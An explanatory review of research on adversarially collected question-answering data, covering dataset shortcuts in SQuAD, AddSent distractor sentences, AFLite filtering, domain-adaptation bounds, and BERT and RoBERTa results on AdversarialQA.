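# Does training on adversarially collected question-answering data make models less reliant on superficial patterns and less brittle?

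## What is adversarially collected question-answering data, and what is it supposed to achieve?

In adversarial data collection (ADC), people build a dataset by writing examples intended to make a live model fail. For question answering, the writer reads a passage, asks a question about it, sees the model's answer, and keeps trying until the model gets one wrong. In standard data collection (SDC), the usual alternative, people write questions without seeing a model's answers. Researchers use adversarial questions as a harder test and as training data. The hope behind training on them is that the resulting models "will rely less on superficial patterns, and thus be less brittle", as Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) put it in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*.

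### The task and its scores

Most of the experiments concern extractive question answering, where the answer is a run of words in a given passage and the model must mark where it begins and ends. The best-known dataset of this kind is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, described in *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Crowdworkers wrote its 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, without a model involved. One paragraph explains that precipitation falls under gravity and that it forms as droplets collide with rain drops or ice crystals "within a cloud". The answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity", and the answer to a question about where the droplets meet the ice crystals is "within a cloud".

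Suppose a model answers that last question with "cloud". Exact match (EM) gives credit only for an answer identical to the reference, so the model scores 0. F1 measures word overlap. Both scores ignore punctuation and articles, so the reference becomes "within cloud". The model's only word is in the reference (precision 1), and half of the reference's words are in the model's answer (recall 0.5). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or 67 on a scale of 100. When several people have supplied reference answers, the best match counts. People reach only 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1 on the SQuAD test set, mostly because their answers differ in inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough".

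### The shortcuts

Any dataset has regularities that predict the answer in that dataset but not in general. These regularities are artefacts, and a model takes a shortcut when it uses one instead of the reasoning the task requires.

A simple shortcut is to take the answer from the sentence that shares the most words with the question. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018) measured how often this would lead to the right sentence. SQuAD passages have about five sentences, and 76.3% of the answers were in the one most similar to the question. BiDAF, a neural reading model that predates large pre-trained language models, scored 80.6 F1 on those questions and 66.4 on the rest. One would expect this gap if BiDAF relies on word overlap, but it doesn't prove that it does, because questions worded unlike the passage may simply be harder.

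A model can also choose an answer by matching its type to the question word. "When" calls for a date, so if the passage contains only one date, the model can answer without the rest of the question. Sugawara and colleagues asked their baseline model when hackers got into the Sony Pictures e-mail system. It answered "November 2014", and it gave the same answer when they cut the question down to the word "When". BiDAF still scored at least 50 F1 on 22.4% of SQuAD questions when given only the first two words of each question.

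The two shortcuts work well together. Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, give the example of a question asking when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church, with a passage that lists several buildings and their dates. Searching for a date next to the church's name is enough to answer it, although the question seems to require combining information from several sentences. They built a deliberately simple network, FastQA, guided by this heuristic, and it performed nearly as well as the best systems of the time. When they examined its answers by hand, the heuristic covered 44 of 50 correct ones, and they could attribute about 35 of 55 errors to its plain application. These samples are small, but they suggest that the heuristic accounted for many of the model's correct answers as well as many of its errors.

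Evidence that models use an answer's position in the passage as a shortcut is more mixed. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained BERT, a pre-trained language model from Google, on only those SQuAD questions whose answer lies in the first sentence. It scored 37.5 F1 on the development set, against 85.1 after training on a random sample of the same size. On questions with answers in later sentences, it scored 12.1. But that training set was artificial, and after training on all of SQuAD, BERT scored 88.7 F1 on first-sentence answers and 88.6 on the others. BERT will therefore learn the shortcut if the training data allow it, but ordinary SQuAD apparently does not.

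Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, compared the shortcuts of overlap, answer type and position. They trained two similar pre-trained models, BERT and RoBERTa, on questions that all of these shortcuts solve, then tested them on questions that only one solves. The models scored highest on questions that only position solves, though they had also learned some of the other shortcuts. *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023) lists seven features, including the length of the answer and its position relative to the question's subject.

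### A demonstration of brittleness

A model is brittle if it is accurate on data like its training data but much less accurate after a change that would not confuse a person. The classic demonstration is Jia and Liang's (2017) *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, which added one sentence to the end of SQuAD passages and left the questions and answers unchanged. Their procedure, AddSent, takes the question, replaces its names and numbers with similar ones and some other words with antonyms, and combines the result with a fake answer of the right type to form a statement. Crowdworkers then correct the grammar and remove sentences that contradict the true answer.

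In one example, the passage states that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in that game. A version of BiDAF answered correctly at first, but changed its answer to "Jeff Dean" after a sentence was added to the end of the passage about a quarterback of that name who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV".

AddSent, which adds a sentence to each passage, lowered the average F1 of sixteen published models from 75.4 to 36.4. It tries up to five wordings of that sentence and keeps the one that lowers the score most, and this selection also lowers human scores, from 92.6 to 79.5. When the added sentence was chosen at random instead, people still scored 89.2, while BiDAF fell from 75.5 to 45.7. In the four models that Jia and Liang examined closely, 96.6% of the failures under AddSent were answers taken from the added sentence. All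 these models date from 2017 or earlier.

Jia and Liang also tried to fix the problem by training on such examples. When they retrained BiDAF on the original data plus automatically altered passages, its AddSent score rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they moved the distracting sentence to the front of the passage and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, barely above the original model's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the fake answers it had seen in training. Adversarial examples made by a fixed recipe have their own artefacts, which a model can learn instead.

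### One round of adversarial collection

In adversarial data collection (ADC), people write the questions instead of a recipe generating them. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure for this and compares the resulting data with SQuAD. Kaushik and colleagues later adopted the procedure's scoring rule for their randomised study.

A crowdworker reads a passage, types a question, and highlights the words that answer it. The model in the loop then answers the same question from the same passage, and the software computes the word-overlap F1 score between the two answers. If the score is above 40, the model wins and the crowdworker tries again. Otherwise the crowdworker wins, and the passage, question and human answer go forward for validation. The fooling rate is the share of attempts that the crowdworker wins.

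The threshold is lenient because two acceptable answers often differ by a word. If the writer highlights "New York" and the model returns "New York City", F1 is 80, and Bartolo and colleagues did not want to count that as a failure. But if the human answer is a single word, a three-word model answer that contains it scores 50 and counts as a success, while a five-word one scores 33 and counts as a failure. In some recorded "failures", the model may therefore have found the right place but given an answer of the wrong length.

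Under this rule, a writer who highlights the wrong words also beats a model that answers correctly, so other people have to check the questions. Bartolo and colleagues gave each question in their validation and test sets to three more crowdworkers and kept it if at least one gave an answer matching the original. They did not check the training questions this way. Instead, they reviewed a sample of each writer's work by hand and discarded all of that writer's work if the writer's success rate fell below 80%. More wrong answers may therefore remain in the training data.

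Two other procedures are also called "adversarial". In adversarial filtering, researchers run a model on existing examples and keep the ones it gets wrong. The construction of HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining two Wikipedia paragraphs, included such a step. The question writers get no feedback from the model, so they cannot probe it for weaknesses and adjust their questions. In automatic perturbation, a program alters existing examples, as AddSent does (with some human help on grammar). ADC is the only one of the three in which a person writes new questions in response to what the model does. Bartolo and colleagues point out that ordinary SQuAD can be seen as a limiting case of their method, in which the model always fails and every question is accepted.

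According to Kaushik and colleagues, Richardson and co-workers suggested adversarial data collection for question answering in 2013, as future work. In 2017 a shared task called *Build It Break It, The Language Edition* had some teams build models and others write examples to break them, though reading comprehension was not among its tasks. Two reading-comprehension datasets from 2019, DROP and Quoref, accepted only questions that a model answered wrongly. Both also restricted the writers. DROP, which tests quantitative reasoning, prescribed certain types of answer, and Quoref focused on questions about which expressions refer to the same thing, already a known weakness of the models. Bartolo and colleagues instead let people attack the model however they liked. Kaushik and colleagues built their collection software on Dynabench, an interface that Kiela and co-workers described in 2021.

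### Two claims in one sentence

The hope quoted at the start is that models trained on adversarial questions rely less on shortcuts and "thus" are less brittle. Researchers mostly test brittleness with out-of-distribution data, meaning questions that come from a different source than the training questions or are written in a different way. Either of these two claims can be true without the other, so a result supporting one doesn't establish the other.

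Even if that training stops a model from using the overlap shortcut, the model may not score higher on another dataset, because the shortcut may well work there. In NewsQA, a set of questions about CNN articles, Sugawara and colleagues found the answer in the sentence most similar to the question 46.3% of the time. The passages have about thirty sentences, so a sentence picked at random would contain the answer only about 3% of the time. A model that stopped using overlap could easily lose points on NewsQA.

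Mikula and colleagues tested debiasing methods, which change the training to suppress a chosen artefact. In many cases, a model came to rely less on the artefact but its out-of-distribution accuracy dropped. In others, that accuracy rose substantially even though the model relied more on the artefact. They attribute this to artefacts that question-answering datasets share, and support the explanation by showing that models trained on different datasets rely on the same features to a comparable degree.

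Better accuracy on new data also does not show that a model has stopped using a shortcut. Training questions that cover more subjects or more kinds of phrasing could raise accuracy without changing the model's reliance on the shortcut. Even a large gain on a test designed to expose a shortcut can mislead, as the retrained BiDAF showed. Measuring reliance on a shortcut requires comparing accuracy on questions where it works with accuracy on questions where it fails, while measuring brittleness requires giving the same unfamiliar questions to models that differ only in their training data.

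### The MRQA sets

Many of the unfamiliar questions come from a shared task on Machine Reading for Question Answering. *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) converted eighteen datasets to a single extractive format. Competitors trained on six, could use six more during development, and were not told which the last six were until the end. The best of ten entries averaged 72.5 F1 on the twelve datasets not used for training, 10.7 points above a BERT baseline.

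Kaushik and colleagues also report results on twelve MRQA sets, but not the same twelve. They name only eleven, all from the training and development groups, and the twelfth is presumably NewsQA. If so, their sets are as follows.

| Set | Source of the questions | Passages | Did the writers work from the passage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Crowdworkers | Wikipedia | Yes |
| NewsQA | Crowdworkers | News articles | No, only headline and summary |
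| TriviaQA | Trivia websites | Web pages | No |
| SearchQA | The quiz show *Jeopardy!* | Search snippets | No |
| HotpotQA | Crowdworkers | Wikipedia | Yes |
| Natural Questions | Google searches | Wikipedia | No |
| BioASQ | Biomedical experts | Research abstracts | No |
| DROP | Crowdworkers | Wikipedia | Yes |
| DuoRC | Crowdworkers | Film plots | No, a different summary of the film |
| RACE | Exam writers | English exams | Yes |
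| RelationExtraction | Templates | Wikipedia | No |
| TextbookQA | Textbook authors | School science textbooks | Yes |

The last column matters because a question writer who can see the passage can easily borrow its wording, which makes the overlap shortcut more effective. The twelve sets are varied, but they are not a sample of all the questions people might ask. Five take their passages from Wikipedia, as SQuAD does, and one of those five, DROP, was itself collected adversarially.

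## Why would training on a model's failures weaken its shortcuts, and when would it not?

Adversarial collection changes which questions a model learns from. Let x stand for a question together with its passage, p(x) for how often writers produce it, and f for the model in the loop. If the dataset keeps only the questions that f gets wrong, their distribution is

p_adv(x) ∝ p(x) × 1[f errs on x]

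where the last term equals 1 if the model errs and 0 if it does not. Dividing by the model's overall error rate turns the right-hand side into a probability distribution. If the model errs on an eighth of all questions, for example, each surviving question becomes eight times as common, and the rest disappear.

The formula assumes that writers produce the same questions whether or not a model is present. In practice, writers see the model's answers and adjust their questions, so p(x) changes too. But selection alone is enough to show why the method might work and how it could fail.

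Training adjusts a neural network's weights to reduce its errors, so examples that it already answers correctly and confidently have little influence. According to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), this is how shortcuts become entrenched. The model quickly learns a shortcut that fits most of the training examples, and those examples then do little to make it learn anything better. It then overfits to the minority on which the shortcut fails, effectively memorising them. Researchers usually respond by rebalancing the data so that the shortcut stops working, but they often need to know in advance what the shortcut is. They can select a model's errors without knowing this. If the model relies on a shortcut, cases where the shortcut fails should be overrepresented among its errors, and may become common enough for a new model to learn from.

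### An illustration

Suppose, using invented numbers, that writers produce 1,000 questions, and in 900 of them the answer is in the sentence that shares the most words with the question. The model in the loop relies heavily on this overlap rule. It answers 95% of those 900 questions correctly but only 20% of the other 100, so it gets 45 wrong in the first group and 80 wrong in the second.

| Set of questions | Rule holds | Rule fails | Share where it holds |
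|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| The model's 125 errors | 45 | 80 | 36% |
| The original 1,000 plus the 125 errors | 945 | 180 | 84% |
| Errors of a model that is perfect on the 900 | 0 | 80 | 0% |
| The original 1,000 plus those 80 errors | 900 | 180 | 83% |

Keeping only the questions the model gets wrong multiplies the odds that the rule holds by the model's error rate where the rule works, divided by its error rate where the rule fails. Here the odds start at 9 to 1 and the error rates are 5% and 80%, so the odds fall to 0.56 to 1, which means the rule holds in 36% of the retained questions. The rule will therefore hold less often after selection whenever the model errs less often where the rule works than where it fails.

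A rule that works 36% of the time is still worth learning, because in a passage of five sentences, about the SQuAD average, a sentence picked at random contains the answer only 20% of the time. If the model had erred on only 20 of the 900 questions, the rule would work on 20 of the 100 retained questions, which is no better than chance. With fewer errors, overlap would become informative again, because the most similar sentence would contain the answer less often than chance. If the model made no errors on the 900, that sentence would never contain the answer, and a new model trained only on the remaining 80 questions could learn to avoid it. This shortcut is just as superficial as the original, and it would give the wrong sentence on 90% of ordinary questions.

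Augmentation, which adds the errors to the original data, largely prevents this reversal, but the correction is also much weaker. The rule still holds in 84% of the combined set, and the main change is a rise in counterexamples from 100 to 180. Bringing the rule down to 50% would take about 2,900 successful questions, or about 23,000 attempts at this fooling rate.

### When the retained answers are unrepresentative

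The example assumes that a question has the same answer wherever it appears. This assumption is called covariate shift. The distribution of inputs, p(x), may differ between training and test data, but p(y | x), the probability of answer y given input x, stays the same. Kaushik and colleagues point out that most research on robustness in language processing relies on this assumption without stating it, and also assumes that each question has exactly one right answer.

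For adversarial selection, the two assumptions are linked. Selection depends on the reference answer as well as the question, so it changes p(y | x) if people disagree about the answer. Suppose that for a question about where a treaty was signed, 70% of writers would highlight the city and 30% the building, and the model answers with the city. Only the questions whose writers highlighted the building count as model failures, so the building is always the reference answer in the retained data.

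Such disagreement is common. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, cite a finding that 36% of the short answers annotators gave in Natural Questions differ significantly from the majority answer. The lenient F1 threshold removes such cases only when the competing answers share enough words.

Selecting questions that the model fails also raises the share of plain mistakes that validation is meant to catch. If the writers in the example above produce 20 more questions with wrong reference answers, and the model "fails" all of them, these questions make up 2% of those written but 14% of those kept.

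### No guarantee for arbitrary new data

Even if covariate shift holds, it guarantees very little. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied a learner that has labelled examples from a training distribution and unlabelled examples from a test distribution. In one simple case, the inputs are points on a line, and the classifier labels everything below a chosen threshold 1 and everything above it 0. The training inputs are at odd-numbered positions and are all labelled 0. The test inputs are at the even-numbered positions in between and are all labelled 1. No point occurs in both sets, so no point changes its label and covariate shift holds. The two sets are also spread over the line in nearly the same way. Yet the threshold that best fits the training data is wrong on almost all of the test data.

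An earlier result, which Ben-David and colleagues build on, gives conditions that do suffice. For any classifier h,

test error of h ≤ training-distribution error of h + λ + d

Here λ is the lowest sum of the two errors that any single classifier in the class can achieve, so it is small only if one classifier does well on both distributions. The distance d measures how much the inputs differ. For each pair of classifiers in the class, the two distributions may assign different probabilities to the set of inputs on which the pair disagrees. The distance is twice the largest such difference across all pairs.

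Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift plus either a small λ or a small d is not enough for any learning algorithm that gets no labelled test examples. They construct two test tasks that look identical to the learner but have opposite labels on every test input. Whatever classifier the learner chooses, its error rates on the two tasks add up to 1, so it is wrong at least half the time on at least one of them.

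We can apply the bound to the invented example if we assume that the models under consideration can distinguish questions where the overlap rule holds from those where it doesn't. The rule holds for 90% of ordinary questions and 36% of the retained ones, so d is at least 2 × 0.54, or 1.08. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing about how a model trained only on the retained questions will do on ordinary ones. With augmentation, the same difference contributes only 0.12. This is a worst-case result about yes-or-no classification, and it doesn't predict that a question-answering model will do badly. But it does mean that no general argument can establish that adversarial training makes models robust to all data. Whether a model is robust depends on the data, so researchers have to test it.

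Giving more weight to the right training examples does not avoid the problem. Ben-David and colleagues describe two tasks with the same training data and the same test inputs, but opposite test labels. Reweighting the training examples to resemble the test inputs lowers the learner's error from about 1 to about 0 on one task and raises it from about 0 to about 1 on the other. Adversarial selection also reweights examples, giving each a weight of 0 or 1, but it bases the weights on a model's errors instead of the test inputs.

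### Losing what the model already does well

Adversarial selection discards the questions that the model in the loop answers correctly, including many that it answers using something useful it has learned rather than a shortcut. Bowman and Dahl object that this can remove whole phenomena or skills that the task requires but the model has already mastered. They call this "mode-seeking" because the selection concentrates on a few kinds of example instead of covering the full range. Their objection extends to questions from human writers working against a model, which they count as "adversarial filtering".

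Their objection is that a benchmark built from a model's failures no longer measures the whole task. In training, the harm would be that a new model never practises the skills the dataset leaves out. If the model in the loop answered every question about dates correctly, a dataset of its failures would contain no such questions. Kaushik and colleagues did find fewer date questions in their adversarial data. The objection seems strongest when a model trains on adversarial data alone. Augmentation keeps the easy questions in the training set, and pre-training may supply some of the missing skills.

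Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, accept that writers might drift towards unnatural examples or a narrow set of unusual ones. They argue that the remedy is more rounds of data collection, because if the model improves after each round, writers have to find new weaknesses, and the rounds together may cover most of what the task requires.

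Coverage also depends on which model's failures the dataset records. The closest evidence comes from active learning, in which a model selects unlabelled examples for people to label, usually the ones it is least certain about. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) used one model to select training examples and then trained a different model on them. They compared the results with training on the same number of random examples, using four text-classification datasets and three kinds of model.

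Models trained on examples they had selected themselves had higher average accuracy than models trained on random examples in 17 of 24 comparisons. When another model had selected the examples, accuracy was higher in only 20 of 48 comparisons and lower in 27. On movie reviews, a recurrent network reached 67.2% with random examples, 67.0% with its own selection and 65.1% with examples selected by a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. Most of the differences are small. On a second task, finding names in text, models trained on another model's selection always did at least as well as with random examples. So selected data can work better for the model that selected it than for later models, but not always.

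It may happen less with the models that most adversarial question-answering studies use. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) found that it is generally reasonable to train one pre-trained transformer, such as BERT or RoBERTa, on data actively selected using another, although this failed in some cases. Transfer worked better when the two models would have selected examples in a similar order. Unlike adversarial collection, active learning selects examples the model is uncertain about, without knowing whether its answers are wrong.

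### A test without human writers

AFLite, an algorithm for adversarial filtering of existing data, isolates the effect of selection, because nobody writes new examples. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe how it works:

1. Train a pre-trained model, such as RoBERTa, on a small part of the data, set that part aside, and use the model to convert each remaining example into a list of numbers.
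2. Split the remaining examples at random many times. Each time, train a simple linear classifier on one part and have it predict the labels of the other.
3. Score each example by how often these classifiers predict its label correctly when it is not in their training data.
4. Remove the highest-scoring examples, provided they exceed a threshold, and repeat until few examples exceed it or the dataset reaches a target size.

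Unlike the selection formula, AFLite uses many classifiers instead of one and can keep examples that they often get right. This seems to make it more thorough. When Le Bras and colleagues removed the most predictable examples in a single pass with one model, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the remaining examples, compared with 62.6% after full AFLite filtering to the same size.

The first test of AFLite used artificial data, with points arranged in concentric circles. A straight line can't separate the circles, but 75% of the points also had extra features that let a linear classifier predict the label. AFLite removed most of these points, which made the task hard for a linear classifier again, though a more flexible one could still solve it. Removing a shortcut therefore helps only if the model can represent the better rule, and otherwise just lowers its accuracy.

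The main experiment used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Le Bras and colleagues trained three versions of RoBERTa: one on all 550,000 examples in the standard SNLI dataset, one on the 182,000 that AFLite kept, and one on a random sample of 182,000. They then tested each version on other datasets without further training. Three of the tests come from HANS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words in ways that can lead a model to assume that one sentence follows from the other.

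| Test (accuracy, %) | All 550,000 | Random 182,000 | AFLite 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, shared words | 88.4 | 56.6 | 94.1 |
| HANS, shared run of words | 28.2 | 19.6 | 46.3 |
| HANS, shared complete phrase | 21.7 | 13.8 | 38.5 |
| World knowledge | 51.8 | 56.4 | 53.9 |
| Basic competence | 77.9 | 68.4 | 79.1 |
| Noisy text | 79.8 | 78.6 | 79.5 |

Training on the filtered data gave a much higher score on HANS than training on the random sample, and a higher score than training on the full dataset, which is three times as large. On the other tests, including four not shown here, training on the filtered and full datasets gave scores within three points of each other. The benefit is therefore largest on tests that target a shortcut, and there is little sign of a general gain in accuracy.

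Le Bras and colleagues report HANS results only for pairs in which the second sentence does *not* follow from the first. A model that had learned the reversed shortcut, treating high overlap as a sign that the second sentence doesn't follow, would also score well on these pairs. The HANS scores alone therefore can't show whether a model ignores overlap or uses it in reverse, though the stable results elsewhere make a wholesale reversal unlikely.

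Filtering reduces at least one known artefact. A model that sees only the second sentence of each SNLI pair should do little better than guessing among three labels, but RoBERTa reached 72.0%. After stricter filtering cut the dataset to 92,000 examples, it reached 48.5%, so some of the artefact remains. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, which suggests that the retained examples are more ambiguous or more often mislabelled. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may also remove genuinely easy examples.

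For question answering, this evidence is only indirect. Le Bras and colleagues filtered QNLI, a version of SQuAD in which the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. RoBERTa's accuracy fell by at least 16 points on the filtered version, but Le Bras and colleagues did not test whether training on the filtered data helped on other datasets.

### Hard examples and the amount of data

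With images, filtering with AFLite worked better than random sampling, but not by enough to make up for the lost data. Le Bras and colleagues used AFLite to select 40% of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested their best model on unusual, hard-to-classify images. It scored 10.4% after training on the filtered images, 8.5% on a random 40%, and 20.6% on all of ImageNet. They suggest that language models can tolerate losing more data because pre-training has already given them good representations.

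*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) analyses the role of data quantity theoretically in a much simpler setting, a linear classifier with N input features and P training examples. A second linear classifier, similar in role to the model in the loop, ranks the examples by difficulty, and those closest to its decision boundary count as the hardest. If P is much larger than N and this second classifier is accurate, the best strategy is to keep only the 2N hardest examples. With a squared-error loss, the test error then shrinks in proportion to N/P instead of √(N/P). For example, with 40 features and 40,000 examples, keeping only the 80 hardest reduces the error from about 3% to 0.1%, ignoring constants.

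When examples are scarce relative to the number of features, it is instead best to keep a share of the *easiest* examples if the ranking classifier is very accurate, and to keep everything if it is not. This is a reason for caution with small adversarial datasets, since a model that relies on a shortcut is presumably a poor guide to the true boundary. But the theory doesn't include a shortcut, and a model doesn't necessarily get examples near the boundary wrong, so we can't tell from the theory whether selecting errors reduces shortcut use.

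Experiments support using hard examples in the later training of language models. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) studied GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several of a model's answers to the same problem and reinforces the better ones. Training on the hardest problems gave the best results in all three models tested. However, the model learns nothing from a problem if all its answers are equally good, so easy problems may be uninformative whether or not the model solves them by a shortcut.

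In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) directly tested the link between difficulty and shortcuts. They used ten datasets with known artefacts, two of them text. In one of the image datasets, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land, so a model can learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. They used five measures of difficulty to select small training sets, then checked accuracy on the group each resulting model handled worst, such as waterbirds on land.

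Measures based on a model's errors or uncertainty were better than chance at finding examples that contradict the artefact on all five datasets with detailed results for this comparison. Measures based on how unusual an example looks to a pre-trained model were barely better than chance on the more realistic datasets. This favours adversarial collection, which selects examples the model gets wrong. But while some methods weakened the artefact in the training set by favouring difficult examples, the models trained on those sets were not reliably more accurate on the group of examples they handled worst. So even a large drop in how often a shortcut works in the training data, like the one from 90% to 36% in the invented example, may leave the model's behaviour much the same.

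## What did the first comparison with ordinary reading-comprehension data find?

Bartolo and colleagues collected adversarial questions against three models of increasing strength, trained new models on them, and compared the results with training on ordinary SQuAD questions. Training on the adversarial questions made BERT and RoBERTa much better at answering other adversarial questions. On ordinary questions, the effect ranged from a gain of about four points to a loss of about eleven, and results were worse when the adversarial questions had been collected against a stronger model.

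### Three adversarial datasets and a matched one

The models in the loop were BiDAF and the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. All three were trained on SQuAD and scored 77.5, 90.3 and 93.6 F1, respectively, on its validation set. Crowdworkers wrote questions about SQuAD passages against one model at a time. Their fooling rate was 59.4% against BiDAF, 47.1% against BERT and 44.0% against RoBERTa.

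Each model's set has 10,000 training, 1,000 validation and 1,000 test questions. Bartolo and colleagues released the three sets together as AdversarialQA. They also make up the first round of Dynabench's question-answering data, according to the dataset's page on Hugging Face. One passage in the RoBERTa set mentions that the painter Tamara de Lempicka married a lawyer named Tadeusz Łempicki, and then that she represented the Art Deco style in the next sentence. The question writer asked, "Into what family did the artist who represented the Art Deco style marry?"

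The fooling rates are too high for selection alone to explain. On SQuAD test questions with one reference answer each, a RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD averages 86.3 F1. With that average, at most 23% of its answers can score 40 or less, which is what counts as a win for the question writer. But the writers won 44% of the time. Faulty questions account for some of those wins, but probably too few to explain the difference, so the writers must also have changed what they asked.

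Bartolo and colleagues compared the adversarial questions with 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions about the same passages, so neither the number of questions nor the choice of passages can explain any difference. They also kept only the most common reference answer for each SQuAD question, since the adversarial questions have only one. This makes SQuAD scores lower than published ones, but comparable across the datasets. They trained every model ten times with different random seeds, and the scores below are averages over those runs.

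### Retraining the same model

A model in the loop scores 0 EM on the questions collected against it, because the procedure keeps only the questions it gets wrong. A new model might do better on those questions simply because it makes different mistakes. To measure this effect, Bartolo and colleagues trained each model again on the same SQuAD data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples.

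On the test questions that had beaten the original BERT, the retrained BERT scored 18.9 EM and 29.4 F1, compared with the original's 5.3 F1. Retraining also raised EM from 0 to 16.1 for RoBERTa and from 0 to 11.6 for BiDAF, each on the questions that had beaten its original version. So nearly a fifth of the questions that beat BERT seem to have depended on quirks of one particular trained copy. In another set of runs, BERT trained on SQuAD alone averaged 24.4 EM on the same questions, so the size of the effect also depends on details of the training.

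We should therefore expect a rise from 0 to about 19 EM even with no change in the training data, so any benefit of adversarial data has to be measured against a freshly trained model. Bartolo and colleagues suggest putting several models in the loop at once, which would make the questions depend less on the quirks of any one model.

Much of the remaining difficulty is common to many models. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a range of pre-trained models on SQuAD and tested them on AdversarialQA. All of the models generally scored lower as the model in the loop got stronger. The questions seemed slightly harder for the model in the loop than for the others, but Phang and colleagues could check this only for BERT and RoBERTa and consider the evidence inconclusive.

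### Transfer to other adversarial questions

The table gives F1 scores for the two pre-trained models. Each training set has 10,000 questions, and "BiDAF-beating" means that the writers tried to write questions BiDAF would answer incorrectly.

| Model | Training questions | SQuAD | BiDAF-beating | BERT-beating | RoBERTa-beating | DROP | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SQuAD | 82.7 | 49.3 | 27.3 | 23.0 | 28.9 | 68.2 |
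| BERT | BiDAF-beating | 80.6 | 61.1 | 48.8 | 42.5 | 50.6 | 69.8 |
| BERT | BERT-beating | 75.7 | 57.5 | 47.9 | 40.0 | 47.6 | 65.7 |
| BERT | RoBERTa-beating | 71.7 | 52.0 | 45.9 | 41.2 | 47.4 | 62.4 |
| RoBERTa | SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 39.4 | 62.8 |
| RoBERTa | BiDAF-beating | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 55.4 | 66.9 |
| RoBERTa | BERT-beating | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
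| RoBERTa | RoBERTa-beating | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 51.2 | 61.6 |

On the questions that had beaten RoBERTa, RoBERTa scores 22.1 after training on SQuAD and 41.0 after training on questions of the same kind. Both scores come from freshly trained models, so chance variation in retraining doesn't explain the difference. The 41.0 score is also well above the 26.7 that RoBERTa reached when retrained on all of SQuAD.

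Training on the questions BiDAF got wrong works almost as well, at 39.9, even though BiDAF is a recurrent network without BERT's kind of pre-training and might have been expected to share few weaknesses with RoBERTa. Many of the actively selected examples that Lowell and colleagues tested did not carry over to other models this well. BERT scores 0.9 points higher on the questions that beat it after training on BiDAF's failures than after training on its own, but this difference is smaller than the variation between seeds. Bartolo and colleagues conclude that adversarial data can stay useful for training after the model used to collect it is out of date.

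How well a larger amount of ordinary data can replace adversarial data depends on the test. On the BiDAF-beating questions, RoBERTa scores 64.3 after training on all 87,599 SQuAD training questions, the same as after training on 10,000 BiDAF-beating ones. On the RoBERTa-beating questions, training on all of SQuAD instead of 10,000 of its questions raises the score only from 22.1 to 26.7. But this test puts SQuAD at a disadvantage, because the RoBERTa that the questions were written to beat was itself trained on SQuAD, and another RoBERTa trained on the same data will share many of its errors.

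BiDAF gained little from training on any of the adversarial sets. When trained on questions it had previously failed, it scored 11.6 on the test questions selected because BiDAF failed them, compared with 15.7 when trained on SQuAD. Its score on SQuAD fell from 54.3 to 20.9. Bartolo and colleagues suspect that BiDAF is inherently limited in what it can learn from such questions. The linear classifier in the AFLite experiment with concentric circles had a similar limit.

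The amount of data probably matters too, since BiDAF has no pre-training. When Bartolo and colleagues added the RoBERTa-beating questions to all of SQuAD, BiDAF's score on the BERT-beating questions rose from 17.3 to 26.7. BiDAF can evidently learn something from adversarial questions, but it apparently needs many ordinary ones as well.

### Transfer to ordinary questions

RoBERTa scores 82.8 on SQuAD after training on SQuAD, but 80.0, 75.1 and 72.1 after training on adversarial data collected with progressively stronger models in the loop. BERT's scores follow nearly the same pattern. The loss of two or three points with BiDAF in the loop is small, given that the comparison model trained on questions from the same source as the test, but the loss of about eleven points with RoBERTa in the loop is harder to dismiss.

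Natural Questions is a fairer test because its questions came from Google searches, unlike those in any of the four training sets. Bartolo and colleagues tested on the 982 questions whose answer is a span of ordinary text. BERT scores 69.8 after training on BiDAF-beating questions and 68.2 after training on SQuAD, while RoBERTa scores 66.9 and 62.8. The advantage shrinks as the model in the loop gets stronger, and both BERT and RoBERTa score lower after training on RoBERTa-beating questions than after training on SQuAD.

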